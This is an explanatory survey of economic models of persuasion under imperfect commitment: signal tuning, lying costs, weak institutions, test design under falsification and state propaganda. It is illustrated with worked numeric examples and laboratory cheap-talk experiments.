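A credulous regulator takes readings at face value and approves any device that reads at least 3/4. At a cost of 4, the inventor tunes a device up to 3/4 if its quality is within 1/4 of that level, and at a cost of 2 he does so if it is within 1/2. If the regulator has no machine and believes whatever he says, she approves everything.

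| What the regulator relies on | Share approved | Her average gain | Tuning cost | Inventor's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest reading | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Trial he designs and commits to | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| His word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading tuned before he knows θ | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Reading tuned at 4 per unit | 3/8 | 3/128 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
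| Reading tuned at 2 per unit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tuned reading, credulous, 4 per unit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Tuned reading, credulous, 2 per unit | 3/4 | −3/32 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| His word, credulous | 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1 |

### What makes the outcomes differ

A tuned reading still depends on the device's true quality. If shifting the reading costs 4 per unit, a device with a quality of 0.3 has no chance of approval, even from a credulous regulator, because tuning its reading would cost more than approval is worth. A credulous regulator who relies on this reading breaks even on average. The inventor's word need not depend on quality at all, so a credulous regulator who relies on it instead loses 1/4 on average.

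The inventor's ability to commit matters far more when he replaces the signal than when he distorts it. If he designs the trial and has to stick to it, he gets the best outcome he could get with a rational regulator, but if she has only his word, he gets nothing. An inventor who can't commit would want her to own the machine, because she would still approve some devices even if she suspected him of tuning every one he could afford to.

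An inventor who distorts her signal, and has to tune before he knows the quality, would like to promise not to tune at all, as the exam candidate would. But an inventor who designs a trial doesn't want to commit to one that reveals every quality exactly, because that would halve his approvals.

The trial works only if the regulator knows the pass mark, whereas tuning, like coaching, is worth doing only if it is hidden. If the inventor could secretly lower the pass mark from 1/2 to 0.4, he would, because the regulator would still approve devices that passed. Expecting this, she would stop trusting the trial.

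The regulator always prefers an honest reading. When tuning costs 4 per unit, a tuned reading is her second choice, and she keeps three-quarters of her gain. She gains nothing from the inventor's trial, although she learns something true from it about every device, because he reveals only enough to make her approve. The inventor does no better on average by tuning at 4 per unit than he would with honest readings. The exam candidates who faced a cutoff and a quadratic cost also broke even.

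Three rows of the table have the same approvals and the same gain for the regulator. She approves exactly the top half of devices when the inventor commits to a trial, when he tunes readings at 2 per unit, and when she is credulous and he tunes them at 4 per unit. An observer who saw only her decisions couldn't tell these cases apart, but asking her the average quality of the approved devices would reveal whether she is credulous. A rational regulator would correctly say 3/4, while the credulous one would say 13/16.

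This difference comes from Bayes plausibility, which applies to distortion as much as to replacement. In every row with a rational regulator, her estimates average 1/2 across all devices, which is the true average. She therefore can't approve more than half of them under any arrangement, because those she approves must average at least 3/4. He can push approvals above half only if the regulator overestimates the devices, as a credulous one does. Her estimates average 17/32 if tuning costs 4 per unit, 5/8 if it costs 2, and 1 if she believes his word.

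### When a cost does the work of a promise

A tuning cost of 2 per unit gets the inventor the same approvals as a binding promise would. Making a device of quality 0.4 read 1 would cost him more than its approval is worth, so the cost keeps it from being approved, much as the trial's pass mark did. But he pays to tune nearly every device she approves, and this uses up half of what the approvals are worth. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2019) similarly describes a sender's lack of commitment as the communication cost of sustaining the beliefs he wants the receiver to have.

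The price has to depend on whether the device is good, because if the inventor could impress the regulator by publicly burning a fixed sum, he would burn it for bad devices as readily as for good ones. Liu and Yu (2024) find that burning money can improve communication, but only with an intermediate degree of commitment, which a mediator provides in their model.

Making distortion more expensive doesn't move the inventor steadily towards the commitment outcome. When distortion costs c per unit, with c at least 2, the regulator approves a share 1/4 + 1/(2c) of devices and the inventor spends 1/(2c) on average. As c rises, the regulator approves fewer devices, and in the limit approves only those that deserve it.

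When tuning costs less than 2 per unit, lowering the cost further hurts him. Suppose it costs 1 per unit and readings can't go above 1. If she approved every device that read 1, he would tune all of them to 1, and the devices she approved would have an average quality of only 1/2. In one equilibrium, she approves a reading of 1 half the time, and he tunes only the top half of devices. Total approvals fall to 1/4, and he keeps 1/8 after the cost of tuning. In this kind of equilibrium, her approvals approach zero as the cost does, and the reading becomes as uninformative as his word.

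Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, get a different result at high costs because they define a false claim differently. In their model, a message states probabilities, such as "this defendant is 50% likely to be guilty". The sender bears a cost only if the claim is wrong on average across all the cases in which he makes it. The prosecutor could truthfully attach this label to his 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, but adding more innocent ones would make it false. When the cost of being wrong is high enough, he can get his full commitment payoff, because the ideal investigation requires no false claims.

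In Kartik's model of lying costs, the sender has to name a particular state, so he can avoid lying only by revealing everything he knows. Very high costs therefore lead to full disclosure. Guo and Shmaya point out that their model and Kartik's capture different ideas of what happens when the cost of lying becomes very high. In their model it leads to commitment, as does a high deception cost in Eilat and Neeman's model.

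When the cost of distortion is lower, Guo and Shmaya's sender makes more extreme claims than he would with full commitment, and the receiver acts on them only some of the time. Both changes reduce the sender's temptation to cheat. Guo and Shmaya suggest Airbnb's "superhost" label as an example of an extreme claim. Superhosts cancel less than 1% of bookings, so two customers who both had cancellations would have good reason to doubt the label.

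Labels like these are sometimes inaccurate in practice. The property website Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya followed 2,150 such homes around Chicago and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. The claim was therefore inaccurate in that market, but these data don't show whether buyers believed it or how much the inaccuracy harmed Redfin.

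### Which model fits propaganda

Bayesian persuasion has become a standard way to model propaganda, and the main argument for it is based on how dictators run the press. Sonin (2025) points out in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* that dictators appoint biased editors or set up censorship offices instead of editing the news in real time. These editors and offices then produce slanted news on their own. As with the inventor's trial, the slant is in place before anyone knows what the news will be.

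In Sonin's model, citizens want to support a leader only if he is competent. State media always report that he is competent when he is, and sometimes when he isn't. If citizens initially think there is a 30% chance that he is competent, the media can lie in up to three-sevenths of the cases where he isn't, as the prosecutor did. At that limit, he gets support 60% of the time.

But propaganda this slanted leaves citizens no better off than ignoring it would, so they won't buy a newspaper to read it. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a citizen and following the news costs her 0.1. To keep her as a reader, the regime can lie in only two-sevenths of those cases, and support falls to 50%.

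Friends can make the regime's problem worse even if they only repeat its own news. Suppose each of two citizens has an even chance of hearing the news from the other for free. Paying for it is then less worthwhile, so the regime does best to cut its lies to one-seventh, which lowers support to 40%. If they always told each other everything, one reader would be enough, and support would return to 50%. Propaganda therefore works best in Sonin's model when citizens either never share news or always do. In Little's propaganda model, everyone sees the government's inflated signal automatically, so the government can't lose its audience.

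The weak point in the argument for commitment is that a dictator can still overrule the editor he appoints. He has the most reason to do so when the news is very bad. If he always overruled the editor at such times, rational citizens would learn nothing from good news. Occasional interference does less damage, because the editor can compensate by lying a little less at other times, as both Little and Sonin note.

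Citizens also have to know how slanted the news is, but censors don't usually publish their instructions. A long record could replace a published rule if people can check old reports against what happened. But in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), where a sender talks to many receivers over time, reputation restores only part of his commitment power. However much he dislikes lying, he never follows the ideal disclosure rule at every point in equilibrium.

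Little accepts that commitment is plausible for the long-term strategies of state-controlled and partisan media. He finds it much less plausible for election campaigns, where a politician is likely to exaggerate if it would help him win.

Little has another objection that applies even when the sender can commit. Commitment mainly helps a sender whose payoff jumps when the receiver's belief crosses some threshold, and the sender needs a good idea of both that threshold and the receiver's prior belief. If every citizen in Little's own propaganda model were rational and didn't care about fitting in, the government would gain nothing by designing the news, because average support would stay the same. Bayesian persuasion therefore suits a regime trying to prevent an uprising better than one that only wants to be more popular.

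Little also doubts that commitment models have produced a simple insight that applies widely. They do show that good news becomes less persuasive the more often the sender announces it, but so do models without commitment. This seems a fair criticism of using them to explain why propaganda works at all. It is a weaker criticism of using them to find how much propaganda could achieve with a rational audience, because the upper limit holds whether or not the government can commit.

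The choice of model also depends on what else citizens can learn. A government that reports on a distant war may be their only source, so its reports replace the signal. A government that inflates economic figures distorts the signal if the figures still move with the economy. Replacement is more vulnerable to outside information. If the regulator's machine gave her an honest reading half the time and she relied on the inventor's trial otherwise, approvals would fall from 1/2 to 3/8. Gehlbach and colleagues note that outside information makes propaganda harder to believe. Distortion can be more robust. Edmond finds that hidden manipulation still helps a regime survive when citizens also have high-quality private information that the regime hasn't manipulated.

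If everyone is rational, neither approach can explain propaganda that moves average beliefs. Little notes that partisan media seem to move them over long periods, and that the simplest explanation is that viewers don't fully adjust for the slant. Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens don't adjust at all. They defend this assumption by pointing to polarization, limited attention and information overload, but acknowledge that it may overstate how well propaganda works.

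Bayesian persuasion also predicts that state media will sometimes admit bad news, and that such admissions will be true. This doesn't fit the Soviet Union's one-candidate elections, in which the government reported turnout and support of 99.9% each. A rational citizen learns nothing about the government's popularity from a result that is the same every time. Sonin (2025), in *The Reverse Cargo Cult*, argues that citizens knew these figures were lies, and that the lies worked by changing what people thought of politicians in general. If people conclude that all politicians lie, including foreign ones, they have less reason to replace their own.

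## Senders who choose a signal and can then falsify it

The inventor either designed a trial and stuck to it or adjusted a reading he hadn't designed. Many senders can both design a signal and distort it. A government that sets up a statistics office can pressure it when the figures are bad, and a prosecutor who orders a forensic test can misdescribe the result. How much the sender still gains from the design depends on what stops him from tampering with the signal afterwards.

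### An institution that sometimes gives way

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who publicly announces a reporting rule for an institution to follow. With some probability, called its credibility, the institution is independent and follows the rule. Otherwise the sender sees the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver sees the message but not who chose it.

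In the main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing 2 earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one. Investing 1 earns it 3/4 in a good economy and loses it 1/4 in a bad one. The firm therefore invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if the chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, and nothing if it is lower. With no information, it invests 1.

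The leader commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is always independent, his best report is "good" in three-quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones. The firm then invests 2 after a good report and 1 after a bad one, for an average of 3/2.

Now suppose the bank's credibility is only 2/3. If the leader commissioned the same report, he would make the bank say "good" whenever he could, so a good report would mean only a 5/8 chance of a good economy. The firm would never invest more than 1. He does better by commissioning a report that always tells the truth. For 120 economies, this gives:

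| | Good economies | Bad economies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bank reports "good" | 40 | 0 |
| Independent bank reports "bad" | 0 | 40 |
| Leader makes the bank report "good" | 20 | 20 |

Of the 80 good reports, 60 are true, which is just enough for the firm to make a large investment. It invests nothing after a bad report, so its average investment is 4/3.

The firm is better off with the weaker bank. It makes an average profit of 1/3, compared with 1/4 when the bank is fully independent, because the leader has to commission a more honest report to make up for his own interference. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. The leader's best results at other levels of credibility are:

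| Credibility | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 (two-thirds) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below two-thirds | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At a credibility of 3/4, the leader loses nothing. His ideal report calls some bad economies good, so he can commission one that never does and produce the false reports by interfering. Below 2/3, even an honest report can't offset the interference. At 0.65, for example, a good report would mean a 74% chance of a good economy, which is slightly too low, and average investment drops from 4/3 to 1.

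Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such sudden drops occur for some prior and some level of credibility whenever there is a truth the sender would rather not reveal. The drops rarely start at full credibility, so the Bayesian persuasion result is usually a good approximation when commitment is only slightly imperfect.

Mistrust doesn't always help the receiver. The firm gains because the leader's original bad report left a one in four chance that the economy was good. The prosecutor's ideal investigation leaves no such doubt, since every defendant it clears is innocent. If he can override it up to three-sevenths of the time, he orders a more accurate investigation and still gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, and the judge gains nothing. If he can override it more often than that, she acquits everyone.

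### A speaker who can misreport what he found

In *Lying in persuasion*, Luo and Rozenas (2025) study a speaker who chooses what information to acquire and can then lie about it to an audience with a yes-or-no decision. If their preferences are far enough apart, the speaker acquires the same information he would if he couldn't lie, and he reports it truthfully. If their preferences are closer, he acquires information that produces more persuasive beliefs, and he lies.

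A version of the prosecutor's problem, which isn't from the paper, shows how the speaker can be honest with the more hostile audience. The prosecutor publicly chooses an investigation, privately sees the result and tells the judge what it was. If he lies, she has a 50% chance of catching him. If she does, she learns the true result and he incurs a penalty worth half a conviction. As before, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty.

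Suppose the judge convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor's ideal investigation then points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. If the judge convicted everyone he reported as guilty, he would lie about the other 40 too, since each lie would gain him half a conviction on average and cost him the equivalent of a quarter of a conviction. Twenty of these lies would go undetected, so only 30 of the 80 defendants who still appeared guilty would be guilty, and she would stop convicting.

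A more accurate investigation wouldn't solve this. Even if it identified all 70 innocent defendants, he would call them guilty, and 35 of those lies would succeed. Together with the 30 guilty defendants, that makes 65, of whom less than half would be guilty.

The prosecutor does best to keep the original investigation and report it truthfully, while the judge, who is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, convicts half of the defendants reported as guilty. A lie then gains the prosecutor a quarter of a conviction on average, which equals the cost of lying, so he has no reason to lie. He gets 30 convictions instead of the 60 he could get with a binding promise.

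If the judge instead convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 40%, the conflict is milder. The prosecutor can choose an investigation that points to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and only 20 innocent ones. Those defendants are 60% likely to be guilty, which is more than the judge requires, so he has room to lie. He reports all 100 defendants as guilty. The judge catches 25 of his 50 lies and convicts the other 75 defendants, 40% of whom are guilty. After penalties, he is left with the equivalent of 62.5 convictions. He would get 37.5 if he reported truthfully to a judge who convicted half the time.

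If the judge caught two-thirds of lies, the prosecutor would no longer gain from lying, and he would get the full-commitment outcome at either threshold. If she caught very few, too many lies would succeed for her to believe him even at the 40% threshold, so he would go back to telling the truth and get few convictions. This fits Luo and Rozenas's finding that the speaker loses more from being unable to commit when lies are harder to detect. It also fits their earlier papers, in which, *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) reports, the speaker lies only when the chance of detection is intermediate.

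In Min and Ederer's own model, better detection leads to more lying. The sender commits to a rule for what he will claim in each state, and a lie is any claim that doesn't match the state. If a lie is detected, he loses only the receiver's trust in that claim. With a threshold of 50% and no detection, the prosecutor would call 30 innocent defendants guilty. If the judge catches half of all lies, the prosecutor calls 60 innocent defendants guilty, 30 of those lies succeed, and the judge convicts the same number of people as before. She gains nothing from the lie detector until it catches more than four in seven lies, because at that point the prosecutor runs out of innocent defendants to lie about.

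Beyond that point, he also calls some guilty defendants innocent. If the judge catches 80% of lies, this gets him about 47 convictions, compared with 44 if he called everyone guilty. When he calls a defendant innocent and she detects no lie, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she convicts. He can therefore get some innocent people convicted by telling the truth about them, which the detector never flags. Min and Ederer also find that better detection can hurt the receiver if the sender can only partly commit.

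### A test that allows for cheating

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a test designer who wants the receiver to make good decisions and knows that the test-taker can cheat. One example is car emissions testing, where manufacturers have used "defeat devices" to lower emissions during the test but not on the road. The designer first commits to a public test. The test-taker then secretly decides how to falsify what goes into it, at a cost that rises with the distance between the truth and the fake. The receiver sees the result and approves or rejects.

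The regulator and the inventor fit this model. As before, the regulator wants to approve only the quarter of devices with a quality of at least 3/4. If the test passed every device with a reading of 3/4 or more and tuning cost 4 per unit, she would approve half of all devices, as the credulous regulator did.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test instead sets a pass mark above the true standard and relies on the inventor to tune good devices up to it, which they call productive falsification. When falsification costs 4 per unit, the best pass mark is 1. Tuning a device of quality 3/4 to that mark costs the inventor exactly what approval is worth, and tuning a worse one costs more, so the regulator approves exactly the devices she wants. At 8 per unit, a pass mark of 7/8 gives the same result.

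When tuning costs 2 per unit, even a pass mark of 1 is too low, because the inventor could afford to tune any device above 1/2 to reach it. The test therefore sometimes passes the worse of these devices at their true reading, which removes his incentive to tune them. A device that reads 0.6, for example, has a 20% chance of approval. Tuning it to 1 would raise that chance by 80 percentage points but cost 0.8, so he would gain nothing. He still tunes devices above 3/4 to read 1, and they all pass.

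If tuning costs less than 2 per unit, the test also has to fail some good devices. Otherwise passing would be valuable enough to make tuning worthwhile for devices below 1/2, and the test could deter that tuning only by approving some of those devices.

For the same inventor, their formulas give these results, as long as falsifying a reading downward is cheap:

| Tuning cost per unit | Chance of approval at 3/4 or above | Chance just below 3/4 | Regulator's average gain | Inventor's net payoff |
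|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.013 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.026 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 0.031 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 0.031 | 0.188 |

A plain reading was worth nothing to the regulator when tuning cost 2 per unit, but this test gets her more than four-fifths of the gain from honest readings.

The inventor's payoff rises, falls and then rises again as tuning becomes more expensive. Between 2 and 4 per unit, a higher cost lets the test pass fewer bad devices and still deter cheating. Above 4, a higher cost allows a lower pass mark, so he spends less on tuning the good devices.

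If cheating is free, the regulator learns nothing from any test of this kind. She would then need a way to detect how much the inventor had tuned a device, so she could give a good result less weight the more he had tuned it.

The solution also assumes that one large falsification costs no more than reaching the same reading in two smaller steps. This is plausible for a defeat device, which is expensive to develop but costs little more to set to a lower emissions figure. It is less plausible for exam coaching if each extra point costs more than the last, as the earlier examples assumed.

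### When a cost can replace a promise

High falsification costs give the regulator her ideal outcome because the designer acts in her interest. When the sender designs the signal, a high enough cost can instead give him his full-commitment outcome, depending on what incurs the cost.

In Nguyen and Tan's model, the sender chooses a signal and can then distort its messages. Suppose the prosecutor incurs a fixed cost if he misreports the result of his investigation. His ideal plan requires only that he report the results accurately, so a cost worth at least one conviction has the same effect as a promise, and he gets his 60 convictions. If the cost is 0.4 of a conviction, the judge can believe him only if she convicts at most 40% of the people he reports as guilty, so he gets 24 convictions.

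Guo and Shmaya's sender pays only if the probabilities he states are wrong on average, and it takes a higher cost to keep him to the ideal plan. If the prosecutor adds one more innocent defendant to the 60 he labels "50% likely to be guilty", he gets another conviction but makes the label slightly wrong for all 61 people. If the cost is proportional to the error, he pays half of what he would pay for being completely wrong about one person. He therefore sticks to the ideal plan if being completely wrong about one person costs him at least as much as two convictions are worth to him.

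Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender. In an earlier draft, *Costly Miscalibration in Communication*, Guo and Shmaya (2018) rule out this outcome here when costs are high enough and take a certain form. The ideal plan is then the only one the sender could follow if both sides are rational and expect each other to be.

If the cost applies to any departure from the state itself, as in Kartik's model, high costs lead to full disclosure instead, and the prosecutor gets only 30 convictions. A cost also substitutes poorly for a promise if the sender has to keep incurring it, as the inventor did when he tuned readings at 2 per unit.

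### What outsiders can check

Sometimes outsiders can't see how a sender assigns messages but can see how often he uses each one, as when universities publish grade distributions. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by reassigning messages while keeping their frequencies the same. Suppose a used-car dealer promises to pass all 30 of his good cars and 30 of his 70 bad ones. If he values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, he gains by failing the good cars and passing 60 bad ones instead, which leaves the totals unchanged. Buyers expect this, so he can't sell any cars. A school that prefers to place its better students would lose by making the same switch, so employers can trust its grades. The prosecutor cares only about the number of convictions, so he wouldn't gain from switching defendants either, and published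 totals could replace his promise.

A sender who can't fake evidence may still be able to hide it. Dai and colleagues identify the risk that a sender might run extra experiments in private, but this threatens only some persuasion plans. Suppose a receiver takes an action worth 2 to the sender if she thinks the state is at least 1/3 likely to be good, and one worth 3 if at least 2/3 likely. If her initial belief is 1/4, his ideal public experiment moves it to either 0 or 1/3. At 1/3, he would like to run another experiment in private and show her the result only if it proved that the state was good. If she doesn't know whether he could have done this, his silence makes her suspicious. The prosecutor avoids the problem because a judge who is already convicting can't do anything more for him, and no new test will help him convict someone the first test has cleared. The problem also disappears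 if the receiver knows exactly how many experiments the sender can run, because he can use up the rest on uninformative ones and show her all the results.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, conclude more optimistically that a sender with an unknown number of experiments can get his full-commitment payoff under general conditions. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart's equilibrium allows her to believe anything, while Dai and colleagues require her to rule out any state that the disclosed evidence rules out. This requirement seems better for hard evidence such as a DNA test.

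*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) lets the sender keep the whole investigation private but limits what he can claim about his findings. In one example, the state has a 25% chance of being good, and the sender gets 1 if the receiver's belief reaches 40% and 3 if it reaches 80%. If he could commit to an investigation, he would choose one that left her belief at either 0% or 80%, for an average payoff of about 0.94. But if he could prove only that the state is at least 50% likely to be good, he would secretly choose a weaker investigation that more often reached 50%, since she couldn't tell the difference. She expects this, so his payoff falls to 0.5. He is guaranteed the full-commitment payoff only if, whatever he finds, he can prove that he didn't find anything worse.

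### Censoring one signal and designing another

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, study a government that censors an outside source of news and also runs its own media. It first chooses publicly how much bad news to censor and how state media will report. If bad news gets through, everyone knows that things are bad. If no news arrives, neither the citizens nor the government can tell whether things are going well or the censor blocked a bad report. The government then decides whether to pay for repression, which forces citizens to comply. Finally, state media report and citizens choose whether to support the government.

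Suppose there is a 30% chance that things are going well, and citizens support the government if they think this is at least 50% likely. The government does best to censor three-sevenths of bad news. Out of 100 cases, citizens then receive no news in 30 good ones and 30 bad ones, so they are just willing to support the government. In the other 40, they receive bad news and the government uses repression. Censorship alone misleads citizens as much as the prosecutor's investigation misled the judge, so the government gains nothing more from state media, which can praise it every day.

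More censorship would make the absence of bad news less reassuring, and to keep citizens' support in the other cases, state media would have to admit some failures. More censorship would also leave the government less able to tell when it needed repression. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that the censorship in their model could be self-censorship by people who fear punishment, which would explain why the government doesn't see the missing news either. They also find that propaganda doesn't become more informative when the government does see what it censors.

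The model can therefore account for state media that never admit bad news, even if every citizen is rational. But it doesn't explain why a government would pay for them, because citizens would behave the same way if state media said nothing.

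## What experiments and market data show

Much of the laboratory evidence on lying comes from cheap-talk games, which test whether people discount what others tell them. These games provide less evidence on whether people can undo a hidden shift in their own signal. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) summarizes 25 years of such experiments. As the theory predicts, senders reveal less as their interests move away from the receiver's, but people rarely choose the particular messages and actions it predicts.

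### Whether receivers discount enough

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), UCLA students played a game with a secret number, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender saw the number and reported it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed bias that both knew. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants and lasted 20 to 31 rounds, and no two participants played together twice.

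| Sender's bias | Correlation of message with truth: predicted | Observed | Receiver's points: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

At every bias except the smallest, messages tracked the truth more closely than in the most informative equilibrium, a pattern Cai and Wang call overcommunication. With a bias of 4, the message should reveal nothing and the receiver should always choose 5. Doing so would have earned receivers about 71.6 points a round, but they earned 65.8, so they lost points by listening to the messages.

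The messages still carried information. When a sender with a bias of 4 said "5", the true number averaged 3.25. By the frequencies in the paper, a receiver who chose 3 after this message would have earned about 80 points, compared with 70 for taking it literally and choosing 5. Subtracting the whole bias and choosing 1 would have earned only 69. Receivers made mistakes in both directions, with some believing every message and others subtracting the full 4.

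Naivety may not be the main reason for the loss. With a bias of 0.5, senders had no reason to lie and receivers had no reason to doubt them, yet receivers still earned 8 points less than they could have, a larger loss than the 6 points with a bias of 4. Cai and Wang find that two models explain the communication patterns fairly well. In one, people have correct beliefs but choose imprecisely. In the other, people reason only a few steps ahead, starting from honest senders and trusting receivers. Deference to experts seems a less likely explanation, because the results hardly changed when senders had only a rough idea of the number themselves. Players did not clearly learn from experience, even over 31 rounds.

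Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a similar game with 60 Caltech students, using the numbers 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. At the largest bias, receivers' choices correlated with the truth at 0.32, where the theory predicts zero. But receivers earned 80.6 points on average, almost exactly what they would have earned by ignoring the messages, because they lost about as much by believing false messages as they gained by believing true ones.

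Confusion about the task probably explains part of the overcommunication. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment with Taiwanese participants and found similar overcommunication. When the same participants played a simpler version with only three numbers, their behavior was closer to the equilibrium.

### Whether honest senders dislike lying

Wang and colleagues tracked senders' eyes to test whether senders reveal too much because lying bothers them. Only one of the 17 senders they tried to classify in the main version of the game fitted the type who simply tells the truth. At the largest bias, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.71 for those who looked less. If guilt were holding senders back, those who paid more attention to the receiver's payoffs should have lied less.

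The senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could mean either guilt or mental effort. Their eye movements suggest effort. Senders looked at the payoffs for the true number about five times as long as at those for each of the other numbers, even though the receiver didn't know which number was true. They seem to have found it hard to see the game from her point of view.

These eye movements were also a signal in the sense used for coached exams, because they varied with the truth whatever the sender claimed. At the largest bias, receivers misjudged the number 78% of the time. Statistical predictions based on the message and the eye data were wrong 38% of the time, and using them would have raised a receiver's earnings from 81 points to 98.

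*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compared the two explanations more directly. A sender saw a color, blue or green, and could say "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver earned 80 points for an action that matched the color, 10 for the wrong one and 50 for a safe action. A sender who saw blue wanted the receiver to know it, but one who saw green preferred the safe action and did worst if the receiver found out. In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and takes the safe action for 50 points, but receivers in the experiment averaged 57.6.

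Participants worked in teams of two and had to explain their suggestions to their teammate, so Lafky and colleagues could see what they expected the other side to do. Most truthful messages were the sender's best choice given those expectations, which were often wrong. Participants also reported the result of a dice roll, where lying paid and affected no other player. Honesty about the dice barely predicted honesty in the games. Senders behaved much the same whether or not the round counted towards the receivers' pay, so kindness to receivers doesn't explain the results either.

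The receivers' trust was partly justified. Senders who saw blue said "Blue" 93% of the time, and senders who saw green said it 43% of the time. Since the two colors were equally likely, the message "Blue" was true about 68% of the time, above the 57% at which a receiver should act on it. A receiver who believed the message would therefore earn less by being more suspicious, even though senders often used it to lie. Identifying credulity requires comparing her response with how senders actually behave, not with how they would behave in equilibrium.

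### Exaggeration that receivers expect

In Stein's model, managers distort their earnings even though investors fully correct for it. Confirming this kind of waste would require evidence of both costly distortion and accurate correction, and Cai and Wang's game shows neither. Lying cost senders nothing, and with a bias of 4 they profited from receivers' mistakes, averaging 36.9 points compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

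Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private preferences send messages to the same receiver. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on. Exaggeration would grow if receivers increasingly discounted the messages and senders had to exaggerate more to compensate, but also if senders took time to learn that they could get away with lying.

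A closer test of the exam model would give the receiver a noisy score and let the sender secretly pay to raise it. The sender's spending alone wouldn't show whether receivers were credulous, since the candidate in the earlier example raised the score by 1/2 whether or not the receiver was credulous. The researcher would have to check whether receivers' estimates were right on average.

Market ratings raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues describe Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated Internet companies on a scale from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). From 1999 to 2001 he gave none of them a 4 or 5. Laboratory senders who had a reason to exaggerate similarly used the lowest of their five numbers in only 8% of 208 rounds. Investors who know that an analyst never gives a rating worse than 3 can treat a 3 as advice to sell, so leaving out the worst ratings need not fool anyone.

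Blodget's rating of LifeMinders, a marketing firm, is harder to excuse. He rated its shares 2 for the short term and 1 for the long term while Merrill Lynch was seeking the firm's business. He kept that rating as the price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and privately told colleagues how bad he thought the company was. Regulators later banned him from the industry for life.

The price fell although the rating stayed the same, so investors as a whole didn't take the rating at face value. But some may have kept their shares because of it. The share price can't rule this out, because it combines the views of investors who discounted the rating with those of investors who didn't. Identifying the credulous investors would require data on who bought and who sold after each recommendation.

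### What commitment changes

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego had 384 students at New York University play a version of the prosecutor's problem. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball, which corresponds to a guilty defendant, and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

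The sender first announced how often he would send each message for each color of ball. This plan was binding in some sessions, but in others the computer followed it only 80% or 20% of the time and otherwise used a second plan that the sender chose in private after seeing the ball. Fréchette and colleagues also varied whether the sender could lie. One rule let him name either color, while the other let him stay silent but not name the wrong color.

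Commitment should make him reveal more if he can lie, as it did for the prosecutor, and less if he can't. If he can neither lie nor commit, he would always report a red ball, so silence would mean blue. If he can commit but not lie, he can promise to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which makes red just likely enough after silence for her to guess it.

The table gives the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make from the senders' messages. It covers the last ten of 25 rounds.

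| Chance that the announced plan applies | Lying possible: predicted | Observed | Lying impossible: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction but were smaller than predicted, especially when lying was impossible. The same senders also understood that they could gain by making a promise before they saw the ball and breaking it afterwards. When they could lie and the announced plan applied 80% of the time, the correlation averaged 0.43 for the plans they announced beforehand and 0.02 for the private ones they chose after seeing the ball.

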